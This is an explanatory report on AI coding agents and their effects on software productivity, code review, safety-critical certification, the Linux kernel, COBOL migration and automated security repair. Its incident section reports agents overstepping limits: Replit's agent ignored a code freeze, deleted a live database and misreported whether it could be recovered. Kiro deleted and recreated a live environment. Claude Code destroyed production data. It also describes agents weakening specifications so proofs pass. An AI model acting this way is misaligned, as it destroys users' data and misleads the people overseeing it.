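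Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could measure how each firm's work changed after adoption and subtract the change over the same period in firms that had not yet adopted a tool. If commits, or saved changes to the code, rose by 25 percent in the first group and by 5 percent in the second, they would attribute the difference of 20 percentage points to the tool. This method works only if the two groups' work would have changed similarly without the tool. Chen and Stratton argue that it would have, because adoption dates depend heavily on how long security checks, legal approval and small pilots take.

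They separated assistants, which suggest code while a programmer works, from agents.

| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Tasks and projects completed | No significant change | No significant change |

The last row measures what the firm delivers, counting a task as complete once its code is in use. For agents, the data rule out an increase in completed tasks of more than 12 percent, so at least half of the 30 percent gain in lines of code did not lead to more completed tasks. Chen and Stratton also estimated how long each task would take an engineer and found no change in the average, so a shift to bigger tasks does not seem to explain the gap.

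They attribute much of the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A small increase in volume can create a large backlog if reviewers are already near capacity. Suppose a team receives 95 pull requests a week and can review 100. If agents raise the number by 23 percent, to 117, the backlog grows by 17 each week and exceeds 200 after three months.

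Bun is an extreme case of AI-written software. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from the project's bot on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27, or about 67 more a day. By mid-August the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests in total. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that six months earlier most of Bun's pull requests had come from people prompting Claude, and that most now came from "Claude prompting Claude".

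The data in Chen and Stratton's study end in March 2026, and GitHub says activity on its platform picked up around June, as models and agent tools improved. Better agents might produce code that reviewers can approve faster, but they would also produce more of it, so we can't tell from the study whether the delay has shrunk or grown since.

### When agents review agents

One way to clear the backlog of code awaiting review is to have AI review it. In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, 47 percent of respondents said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Kerner reports that the survey reached 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers conclude that human review is overwhelmed and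 that agents shouldn't check their own work. The survey is therefore better evidence that these practices are common than of how common they are.

In the same survey, 82 percent of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, when asked how well they understand such code, 58 percent said they grasp its intent but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18 percent said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how much of the system a change could affect. A person may therefore approve a change that was checked mostly by tests, much as a rushed judge may sign off on a risk score's recommendation.

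A second agent adds the most protection if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one bug in ten. Together they will miss only one in 100 if their misses are independent, but still one in ten if they always miss the same bugs. Sumner tried to make the Bun reviews more independent by hiding the first agent's reasoning from the reviewers. That removes one source of shared error, but the writing and reviewing agents were both Claude, so any gap in the model's knowledge of Zig or Rust would have affected both. Using a different company's model as the reviewer might help more.

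Few organizations collect the data needed to tell whether their process for writing and checking code with AI works. Only 22 percent of respondents said their organizations track defects that reach users, while 30 percent said they track how much AI text they pay for. Fourteen percent said their organizations had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

### Do people still need to read the code?

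On July 23, 2026, Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to write readable code, announced that he no longer read any of the code his AI agents wrote. He said this was the only way to benefit from their speed. Instead, he made their work pass many automatic checks. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes the announcement and notes that Martin has since retreated from part of this approach.

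Martin's checks included ordinary tests, measures of code quality and mutation testing, which checks the tests themselves. In mutation testing, a tool deliberately introduces small errors into the code, such as changing "more than" to "less than", and counts how many the tests detect. If the tests miss most of these errors, they would probably miss real ones too.

Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then reconsidered because reading had never guaranteed correctness either. Research suggests that code review is among the better ways to find bugs, but even careful reviewers miss some. Seemann concludes that a process without human readers would only need to work better than one with them, just as a self-driving car would only need to be safer than a human driver. He doesn't claim that anyone has reached that point, but sees no inherent barrier to it.

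The main objection is that a test checks only what somebody thought to specify. Seemann considers missing tests the most common mistake in test-driven development, in which programmers write each test before the code it checks. A programmer might test that a shop applies a discount code correctly but never consider a customer who enters it twice. An agent that writes both the program and its tests may overlook the same case in both, and every test will still pass.

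Bun's regressions support this objection, since the new version passed more than a million checks with bugs still in it. But they are weaker evidence that reading the code would help, because Sumner had read a lot of it himself with the two versions side by side, and agents had reviewed every line. The bug with the disappearing instruction came from two lines that look alike, the kind of error a tired human reader would miss.

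Some testing methods depend less on specified cases. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and looks for crashes. Since the merge, Bun's team has run its parsers, the parts that interpret files and text, 100 billion times this way. This has led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review. But fuzzing works best for failures that a computer can detect without a correct answer to compare against. It would catch a crash in a payroll program more easily than a tax rate that was one point too high.

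Rewrites have a further advantage because the new program can be tested against the old one. Willison (2026) quotes the developer who used agents to translate part of LibJS, the JavaScript engine of the Ladybird browser, into about 25,000 lines of Rust, and who required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. A new feature has no earlier version to compare against. The success of the rewrites is therefore good evidence for relying on tests when translating a program, but much weaker evidence for relying on them when writing a new one.

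Besides finding bugs, people read code so that someone understands it well enough to repair it at short notice and someone can answer for it. Seemann imagines a programmer telling a judge that the language model wrote the bug, and the judge replying that the programmer had signed off on the release. Respondents to the LeadDev survey disagreed about whom to hold accountable if one agent wrote a change, another reviewed it and an automated system merged it. Forty-eight percent chose the person who requested the change, and 14 percent chose the person who approved it.

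A practical compromise is to have people read only the changes that could do serious harm. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review, while those affecting payments, access rights or database structure should go to an engineer responsible for that area. Somebody must first sort the changes correctly, however, and in the survey CodeRabbit sponsored, 68 percent of respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

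## Is AI writing software that lives and infrastructure depend on?

AI already helps write the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers and every Android phone. It is much less clear whether AI has written code that flies an airliner or controls a pacemaker. The law partly explains the difference. Before selling an airliner or a pacemaker, a manufacturer must get a regulator's approval and show how it developed the software. Changes to the Linux kernel need approval only from the project's maintainers, even though hospitals and power companies run Linux.

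### What an AI-written function would have to pass in aviation

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. EASA, the European aviation regulator, describes it in *AMC 20-115D* as a set of objectives, activities that can achieve them, and evidence that the developer has achieved them. The US regulator's guidance is largely the same. The number of objectives depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71. Level D has 26, and Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has none.

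Suppose a coding agent writes a function that sounds an alarm if an aircraft is flying low and either its landing gear is up or its flaps are not set for landing. DO-178C doesn't specify who or what must write the code, but it does require engineers to start with a requirement for the whole aircraft, turn it into requirements for the software, and refine those until a programmer could code from them. The agent would write the function only after those steps.

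Reviewers then compare the code with the project's coding standard, which covers matters such as which parts of the programming language to use and how to avoid unsafe constructs (*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, 2025). *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) checked code from five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, against one such standard, MISRA C++, and warned that developers must analyze AI-written code carefully before using it where safety matters. The coding standard is probably the easiest requirement to meet, though, because ordinary software can detect most violations and an agent can correct them.

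Traceability is harder, because at Level A developers must link every requirement to the code and tests that implement it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) notes that code with no requirement behind it is a certification problem even if it works correctly. If the agent added a sensible-looking feature that silenced the alarm when the altitude reading seemed implausible, the engineers would have to either remove it, or write a requirement for it and assess its effect on safety.

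#### Testing every condition

DO-178C also sets how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* explains that Level C calls for statement coverage, meaning the tests run every instruction. Level B adds decision coverage, so each decision must come out both true and false. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), where the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough to show this for the alarm.

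| Test | Flying low | Gear up | Flaps wrong | Alarm should sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in height, tests 1 and 3 only in the gear, and tests 3 and 4 only in the flaps. Test 1 alone could run every instruction, and tests 1 and 2 would satisfy decision coverage. If the agent had written the flaps check backwards, tests 1 and 2 would still pass, but tests 3 and 4 would fail. A decision with 10 conditions needs at least 11 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

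#### Could one AI check another?

For many Level A objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking. A tool can do this instead, but if nobody checks the tool's output, its maker or user must first qualify the tool, which means proving it reliable enough for the job. Qualifying a tool that writes Level A code requires about as much evidence as Level A code itself does.

Aircraft makers already use qualified programs that turn engineering diagrams into code. Each program has its own written requirements and always produces the same code from the same diagram. A large language model has billions of numbers learned from data, and nobody can trace each one to a requirement, so it is hard to see how anyone could qualify one under the current approach. The practical alternative is to treat the model's code as untrusted and check all of it. This saves only part of the work, because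 writing the code is one step among many.

*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) applied such checks to a drone program that included automatically generated code. Test coverage revealed possible improvements even in the generated code, and closing the gaps took repeated rounds of testing. It also used bounded model checking, in which a computer examines every way a program could behave up to a fixed number of steps. The study was a research exercise, so it shows what the process involves but not that a regulator has accepted the result.

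### Cars and medical devices

The equivalent standards are ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 62304 for medical devices. Both require developers to write down requirements, link them to tests and do more work where a failure could cause more harm.

| | Aircraft: DO-178C | Cars: ISO 26262 | Medical devices: IEC 62304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest grade | Level A: failure could be catastrophic | ASIL D: severe, likely and hard to control | Class C: failure could kill or seriously injure |
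| Test coverage at that grade | MC/DC required | MC/DC highly recommended | No set measure |
| Development tools | Qualify a tool if it replaces a required step and nobody checks its output | Grade a tool by whether its errors could matter and whether someone would notice | No grading scheme, but quality-management rules cover some tools |
| Approval before sale | Aviation regulator | Government approval in Europe; manufacturers certify their own cars in the US | Regulator or an approved outside body, for most higher-risk devices |

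In ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure to the situation (1 to 4) and how hard it would be for the driver to keep control (1 to 3). The standard's table of grades is equivalent to adding the three ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the top grade, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Sudden loss of braking could score 3 + 4 + 3 and be graded D, while the same failure in a situation drivers seldom meet, with an exposure of 2, would score 8 and be graded B. An AI agent's code would therefore need different checks depending on where in the car it ran.

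IEC 62304 also allows developers to consider protections outside the software when they assign its safety class. If a mechanical valve prevents a dangerous dose whatever the program does, the program may belong in a lower class and need less detailed documentation. An AI-written function could go into the device with much lighter scrutiny, but this is reasonable only if the valve works.

The US car market has the weakest pre-sale checks of the three. No American official has to approve a car's software before the car goes on sale, so the manufacturer's own engineers largely decide whether agents may write it, though the government can order a recall later.

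### What regulators and toolmakers have done

US and European aviation regulators are working on guidance for AI that emphasizes validating models, making them transparent and monitoring them in use, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. European regulators have tended to write standards first, while US regulators have started from particular applications. The guidance is for AI that runs on the aircraft, such as a model that recognizes a runway in camera images. A language model used to write ordinary code doesn't run on the aircraft, and the code it writes is subject to the same objectives as any other code.

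Toolmakers are preparing for AI to be used in safety-critical software. In November 2026 AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* advertised a product that combines AI-written code with mathematical proof and records of requirements. The same month, an engineer at the toolmaker TASKING argued in Electronic Design's *Agentic AI Workflows* (2026) for agents that help verify car software under human supervision. Verification takes up much of the work under safety standards, so it is a sensible place to apply AI. But both companies have products to sell, and a product announcement isn't evidence that AI-written code is in use. It remains unclear whether any certified car, certified aircraft or approved medical device runs it.

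### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is critical software under the US government's definition, which includes operating systems. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's own documentation, bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, in which a contributor certifies the right to submit a change. Only a human may add it, and that human must also review all the AI-generated code.

Until October 2026, kernel contributors who used AI were also supposed to add an "Assisted-by" tag. In a July message to the developers' mailing list, Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, counted 706 tagged changes in an early version of Linux 7.2, about 5 percent of the total. The Linux news site LWN counted 1,884 tagged changes among the 18,533 in the next version, or about 10 percent, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*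 (2026).

These figures are a minimum. At a meeting of about 30 senior developers in Prague on October 8, Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that roughly 90 percent of contributors now use language models. Even if he is right, AI may have helped write a smaller share of changes, since contributors may not use it for every patch. The doubling between versions could also mean that more people were obeying the rule.

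#### Dropping the tag

Attendees at the meeting agreed to drop the tag because so many contributors ignored it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thought many were ashamed to admit using AI, and he feared a mandatory tag would put people off the tools. He expects contributors to understand what they submit, however they produced it. Maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, and attendees suggested contributors put this in the cover letter, which doesn't become part of the kernel's permanent record.

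Not everybody wanted this. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, had argued in a July mailing list reply that the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that if serious defects appear, it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code caused them. Corbet gave a similar reason for having the tag. If one model turned out to be prone to a certain type of security flaw, developers could find the changes it had worked on.

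The objection is fair, but a tag that most people ignore would have given a misleading comparison. Suppose AI helped with half of all changes, only a fifth of those were tagged, and AI-assisted changes had two defects per hundred while the others had one. The untagged changes would then have about 1.4 defects per hundred, because many of them would also be AI-assisted. Tagged changes would appear to have about 40 percent more defects than untagged ones, when AI assistance was really associated with twice as many. Enforcing the rule would have made the comparison useful, but maintainers can't reliably detect a contributor who lies.

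#### Reviewers and the volume of changes

Linux 7.4 had the busiest merge window on record, with 19,671 changes since 7.3, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). The merge window is the short period in which maintainers accept new features. This one brought in more changes than LWN had counted in nearly the whole 7.3 cycle, though LWN's count excluded merge commits, which only join branches of code. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Torvalds doesn't think AI is necessarily the only cause. Developers also expect 7.4 to be supported for years, which gives them a reason to hurry their work into it.

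AI now reviews kernel changes too. In *Citation Needed*, Tabba (2026), a Google engineer, explains that Sashiko, a review bot that runs on many of the mailing lists, finds real bugs but sometimes invents them. In a difficult part of the kernel, it may confidently report a bug based on a hardware detail that doesn't exist. Tabba argues that such a report is worse than a missed bug because a maintainer has to spend time disproving it. That is true of many minor bugs, but missing a flaw that let attackers take over millions of servers would do far more harm than a false report.

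Evidence is mixed on whether AI helps or burdens maintainers. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a reviewer quit because of time wasted on poor AI-written patches. In November 2026, however, Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported that one part of the kernel, the Berkeley Packet Filter, had received more AI-written fixes than AI bug reports. A correct fix is more useful to a maintainer than a report alone.

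### Old banking and government code

Many banks still depend on programs in COBOL, a business language from 1959. OpenAI puts the share at about 40 percent worldwide, according to 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026), and programmers who can maintain these systems are getting scarcer. *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest models do substantially better on its tests of COBOL and other old languages. Smith adds that the harder part is preserving the business rules, the exact arithmetic and the way the system behaves in use.

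A plausible translation can get arithmetic wrong. If an account holding $1,250 earns 0.35 percent interest in a month, the exact amount is $4.375. COBOL drops the extra digit unless the programmer tells it to round, so the bank pays $4.37. A translation that rounds in the usual way would pay $4.38, and both versions look correct to someone who doesn't know COBOL's rule. Over many accounts, the average difference would be about half a cent, so a bank that calculated monthly interest on ten million accounts would pay out roughly $600,000 more a year.

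Like the teams behind the large rewrites, a bank can check the new system against the old one, in this case by running both on the same transactions. But a month of transactions can miss a rule that applies only on February 29 or when somebody inherits a joint account. *COBOL still runs critical business systems* (Nordqvist, 2026) explains that decades of such rules, along with links to other systems, keep COBOL in place. Nordqvist describes a market moving toward gradual modernization instead of wholesale replacement, which limits how much a single bad translation can break.

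It is hard to find independent evidence that a bank or government has put an AI-converted core system into service. IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) is a vendor's account of work at APIS IT, which provides computer services to the Croatian government. Some of APIS IT's programs dated from the early 1990s and had little or no documentation. IBM says its AI tool, Bob, produced documentation ten times faster, and that operators checked it and found it completely accurate. If so, this is valuable, because replacing a program safely requires knowing what it does. But the result covers only explaining old code, which leaves people to decide what to do with it. It doesn't show that Bob can do the riskier job of replacing the code.

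### Automatic repair of security flaws

The best public measurements of AI on critical code come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. It tested systems that found and repaired security flaws without human help. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs of the kind that infrastructure depends on. The table compares the results, reported in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), with those of the semifinal a year earlier.

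| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

These results combine the work of all the teams (seven in the final), so no single system necessarily did this well. The finalists patched about 80 percent of the planted flaws they found. Patches took 45 minutes on average and ranged from one line to more than 300.

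The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them. These results are more relevant to ordinary use than those for the planted flaws, but they were uneven. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patches were for Java programs and none were for the six real flaws in C programs. C is the main language of the Linux kernel and much other infrastructure. Six flaws are too few to show that the systems were bad at repairing real C code, especially since they did about equally well with both languages on the planted flaws.

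#### What the $152 covers

DARPA emphasized an average cost of about $152 per task, but the cost per patched flaw was much higher. A successful task could also be a demonstration that a flaw exists or a correct assessment of a bug report, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. Computing and language models cost $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,400 successes at $152 each. The same total divided by the 54 patched flaws, 43 planted and 11 real, is about $6,600 per flaw.

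That is still cheap for fixing a serious flaw in software that millions of people use, and one team working alone would probably have spent less per repair than seven teams duplicating each other's work. Neither figure includes the cost of the two years the teams spent building their systems, or the $8.5 million in prizes for the top three.

#### After the competition

DARPA then offered the finalists up to $200,000 each to use their systems on important open-source software and work with its maintainers. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That figure doesn't include how many patches maintainers accepted, so it doesn't measure how much of the software became safer.

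A patch can also pass its test without fixing the flaw. To show that a flaw exists, a system usually supplies an input that triggers it, such as an image file that crashes a program. A patch passes if the file no longer causes a crash and the program's other tests still pass. It might do this by rejecting only that file, or all files of its size, which leaves the flaw open to a slightly different attack. Maintainers therefore still have a reason to read AI-written patches, but also a reason to hurry, because an attacker with similar tools may find the same flaw. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), an analysis of the competition, describes the competing systems as fully autonomous, but in ordinary use, a program's owner decides whether to install their patches.

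### Formal proof

Formal proof offers a way to accept code that nobody has read. A proof shows that a program gives the right result for every input allowed by its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, whereas a test covers only particular inputs. A computer checks each step of the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

Programs that search a sorted list often calculate the middle of two positions, low and high. The obvious method is (low + high) ÷ 2, but many programs can only store whole numbers up to 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.5 billion and high is 2 billion, the sum is too big, and the program may get a negative number or crash. Ordinary tests would probably miss this because they use short lists.

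A proof tool would require proof that the sum always fits, and there is none. The agent could instead write low + (high − low) ÷ 2. Since low is never greater than high, the difference can't be negative, and half of it can't exceed the whole. Adding that half to low therefore gives a result no greater than high, which already fits. This argument covers every pair of positions, including the billions that nobody will test.

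AdaCore's product uses SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for this kind of proof. Developers state what must be true before and after a piece of code runs, and the tool tries to prove that if the first condition holds, the second will too. If the proof fails, the code may be wrong, or the tool may need more help to complete the proof. Aviation standards already let developers use formal proof in place of some tests.

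The guarantee also depends on the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware working as expected, and it covers only what the specification mentions. If the specification sets no time limit, a program can be proven to give correct answers and still give them too late to stop a car.

#### When the specification is wrong

A specification for a drug pump might require only that it never exceed a maximum rate. A program that never turns the pump on would meet this requirement. The developers might add that the pump must deliver the prescribed dose for each kilogram of the patient's weight, and a tool could prove that the program does so. If a nurse then enters a 70-kilogram patient's weight in pounds, the program will read 154 as kilograms and deliver 2.2 times the intended dose. The proof is still valid, but it relied on the false assumption that the weight would be entered in kilograms.

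People can get the requirements wrong even for certified software. Boeing's 737 MAX had a control function called MCAS that repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The software did what its requirements specified, so a formal proof that it met them would not have prevented the crashes.

AI could make wrong specifications more common if the same agent writes the specification and the code. As with tests, it might make the same mistake in both. It might also weaken a requirement it can't satisfy so that the proof succeeds, a shortcut similar to the empty stand-ins in the Bun rewrite. People therefore still need to read the specification carefully, but proof can greatly reduce how much they have to read. A specification for a sorting program takes a few lines, while a fast implementation may take hundreds. But for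 a bank's interest rules or an aircraft's behavior in an emergency, the specification may be nearly as long and difficult as the program, and the people who know the requirements may have retired.

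## What has gone wrong when AI changed live software?

A mistake in the live version of a program, which programmers call production, can stop a business. Since 2025, coding agents with access to live systems have deleted databases and taken a cloud service offline. Accounts of these incidents come mostly from victims, companies and unnamed employees, who often disagree about how much AI was to blame.

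### The Replit agent and the deleted database

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, used Replit's AI agent to build an app for its members. He declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, but the agent kept making changes and deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

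The agent could delete live data because Replit apps then used the same database for testing, which Lemkin had not realized. Developers normally test on a separate copy, where a deletion does little harm. According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. Lemkin had given it eleven warnings in capital letters, but it was still able to delete data.

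Lemkin reported the deletion on July 18 and had the data back by July 19. He had nearly given up on recovering it because the agent wrongly told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore a database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that the rollback worked. Replit's quick-start guide explained that rollbacks cover database changes, as The Stack pointed out, but the agent could not access the company's documentation.

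The agent's explanation of its behavior is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible account of its actions whether or not it is true. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced a confession that it had panicked and destroyed "months of work in seconds", according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had been using Replit for about nine days, so "months of work" was probably wrong, and so was the agent's answer about the rollback. The shared database and the commands the agent ran explain more than its claim of panic does.

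Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating test databases from live ones, so that the same mistake would by default destroy only test data. It also made projects easier to restore and started work on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze.

### Kiro and the 13-hour interruption

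Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and uses. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let Kiro change a live system. It chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's findings and Amazon's reply.

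An environment is the set of servers, settings and connections that a program runs on. Engineers often describe it in a file, and software builds it from that description. Deleting a faulty environment and rebuilding it is a quick and common fix during testing, but in a live system customers lose the service until the rebuild finishes. The published accounts leave out what change the engineers wanted, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable Kiro's choice was.

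Amazon confirms the outage but denies that AI caused it. The company blames user error, saying that a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) gave an engineer broader access than intended. It calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also says that Kiro requests authorization by default before taking any action. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one region in mainland China, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

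If Kiro asks by default, somebody must have either approved the deletion or allowed Kiro to act without asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, which suggests the latter. The newspaper also reported that AI tools at AWS had the same permissions as the engineers operating them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required. These details support Amazon's point about access but also show the company had left an agent's decision unchecked.

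The Financial Times reported a second incident, involving another Amazon assistant, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. Too few details are public to reconstruct what happened.

### Amazon's retail outages

Amazon's shopping site had two large outages in the first week of March 2026. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. On March 5, a faulty software deployment stopped customers from completing purchases or checking prices for nearly six hours. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives the reported losses as 120,000 orders in the first outage and 6.3 million in the second.

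The Financial Times saw a briefing note for an Amazon engineering meeting about the site's problems. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single fault had wide effects, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the incidents' common features (*Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*). Somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). Amazon may have wanted to hide the connection, or a colleague may have decided that the reference was wrong.

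Amazon says the outages were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still considers the cause unrelated to AI, because the engineer made the error and the company's systems let it have a broader impact than they should have.

An internal review gave AI a larger role, naming Amazon's Q as one of the primary contributors to the March 2 outage, according to a Business Insider passage quoted in *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*. The review and Amazon's statement that no incident involved AI-written code could both be accurate if Q gave bad advice and a person made the change. In that case, Q would have been at one of the two lowest degrees of delegation, informing or advising an engineer who made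 the decision.

If only the March 2 incident involved AI, then the March 5 outage, in which Amazon lost about 50 times as many orders, did not involve AI. Amazon's internal findings also included problems unrelated to who writes the code. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a digest of Business Insider's reporting, mentions weak safeguards, data corruption and bypassed authorization. Amazon responded with a 90-day program of extra approvals, documentation and automated checks for about 335 critical systems. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would also need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies this.

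Amazon had also cut thousands of jobs. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, though Amazon disputes the connection. Because the company was adopting AI tools and cutting staff at the same time, a rise in outages alone would not show which change caused it.

### Would a person with the same access have done the same?

Amazon defends itself by comparing the agent with a person who has the same permissions. This is a useful test for all these incidents, as long as we ask both whether a person could have caused the damage and how likely they would have been to cause it.

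People could have caused such an outage too. *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) attributes a 2017 outage at an Amazon data center in Northern Virginia to a typo. The outage disrupted Slack, Trello and many other services. In December 2021 an automated program designed to make Amazon's network more reliable instead set off a surge of traffic that knocked out the company's monitoring systems (Fortune, 2021). Both outages disrupted far more than Cost Explorer, and neither involved a coding agent. They support Amazon's view that broad access is dangerous whoever has it.

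Amazon's argument is weaker on likelihood. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer with Kiro's permissions would delete a live environment in one change out of 10,000, and an agent in one out of 1,000. Amazon could truthfully say that the same outage could happen by hand, but it would be ten times as likely with the agent. The real figures would have to come from Amazon's records. The company told The Register that it had "not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools", according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. This is a better argument than the claim that anyone could have done it, but outsiders cannot check it.

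A person in the AI's place would probably have avoided some of these failures but might have caused others. A contractor whom Lemkin had told eleven times to change nothing would almost certainly have left the database alone, so the agent's failure to follow instructions was itself a cause. But the contractor could have wiped the live data by accident during an ordinary test, because the app had only one database. An engineer who knew Cost Explorer well would probably have expected the deletion to interrupt it. Amazon's case is strongest for the March 2 outage, because a colleague who had read the outdated wiki could have given the same advice, though a person might have noticed that the page was old.

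Another deletion falls somewhere in between. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent began destroying the live system, including a database with years of course data. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev might have made the same error by hand, but he wrote that letting the agent make and execute the changes from start to finish had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. He recovered the data with help from AWS support.

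Tighter permissions would have prevented the Kiro outage, and a more cautious agent probably would have too, so "user error, not AI" wrongly rules out the AI as a cause. Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer blaming user error, because it sells Kiro to its cloud customers. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, cannot recall AWS ever demanding that the newspaper correct its coverage of a routine disruption. But he sees nothing unusual in the frequency or severity of Amazon's outages, and does not think AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous.

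### The outages of November 2026

Seven large organizations had technical failures between November 11 and 17, 2026. The table is based on the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

| Date | Organization | What failed | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email, Teams and Copilot | A failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix |
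| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Communications, which grounded flights nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| November 16 | United Airlines | Systems needed for departures | A system outage |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| November 17 | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
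| November 17 | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | A technical issue |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal classified network | Routine maintenance, which an official linked to security patches |

Microsoft said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents", and nobody else who explained an outage said that AI had changed the software. The government and most of the companies said there was no evidence of a link between the failures or of a cyberattack. Even so, AI became the most widely suspected cause. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) treats the outages as AI-driven in its headline, but quotes a writer who thought the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence".

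Coincidence is a reasonable explanation, because random events often cluster. If newsworthy outages happened independently at an average of three a week, a week with seven or more would occur about once every 30 weeks. Attention also makes a cluster look bigger, since trouble signing in to a hotel website would rarely make national news in an ordinary week.

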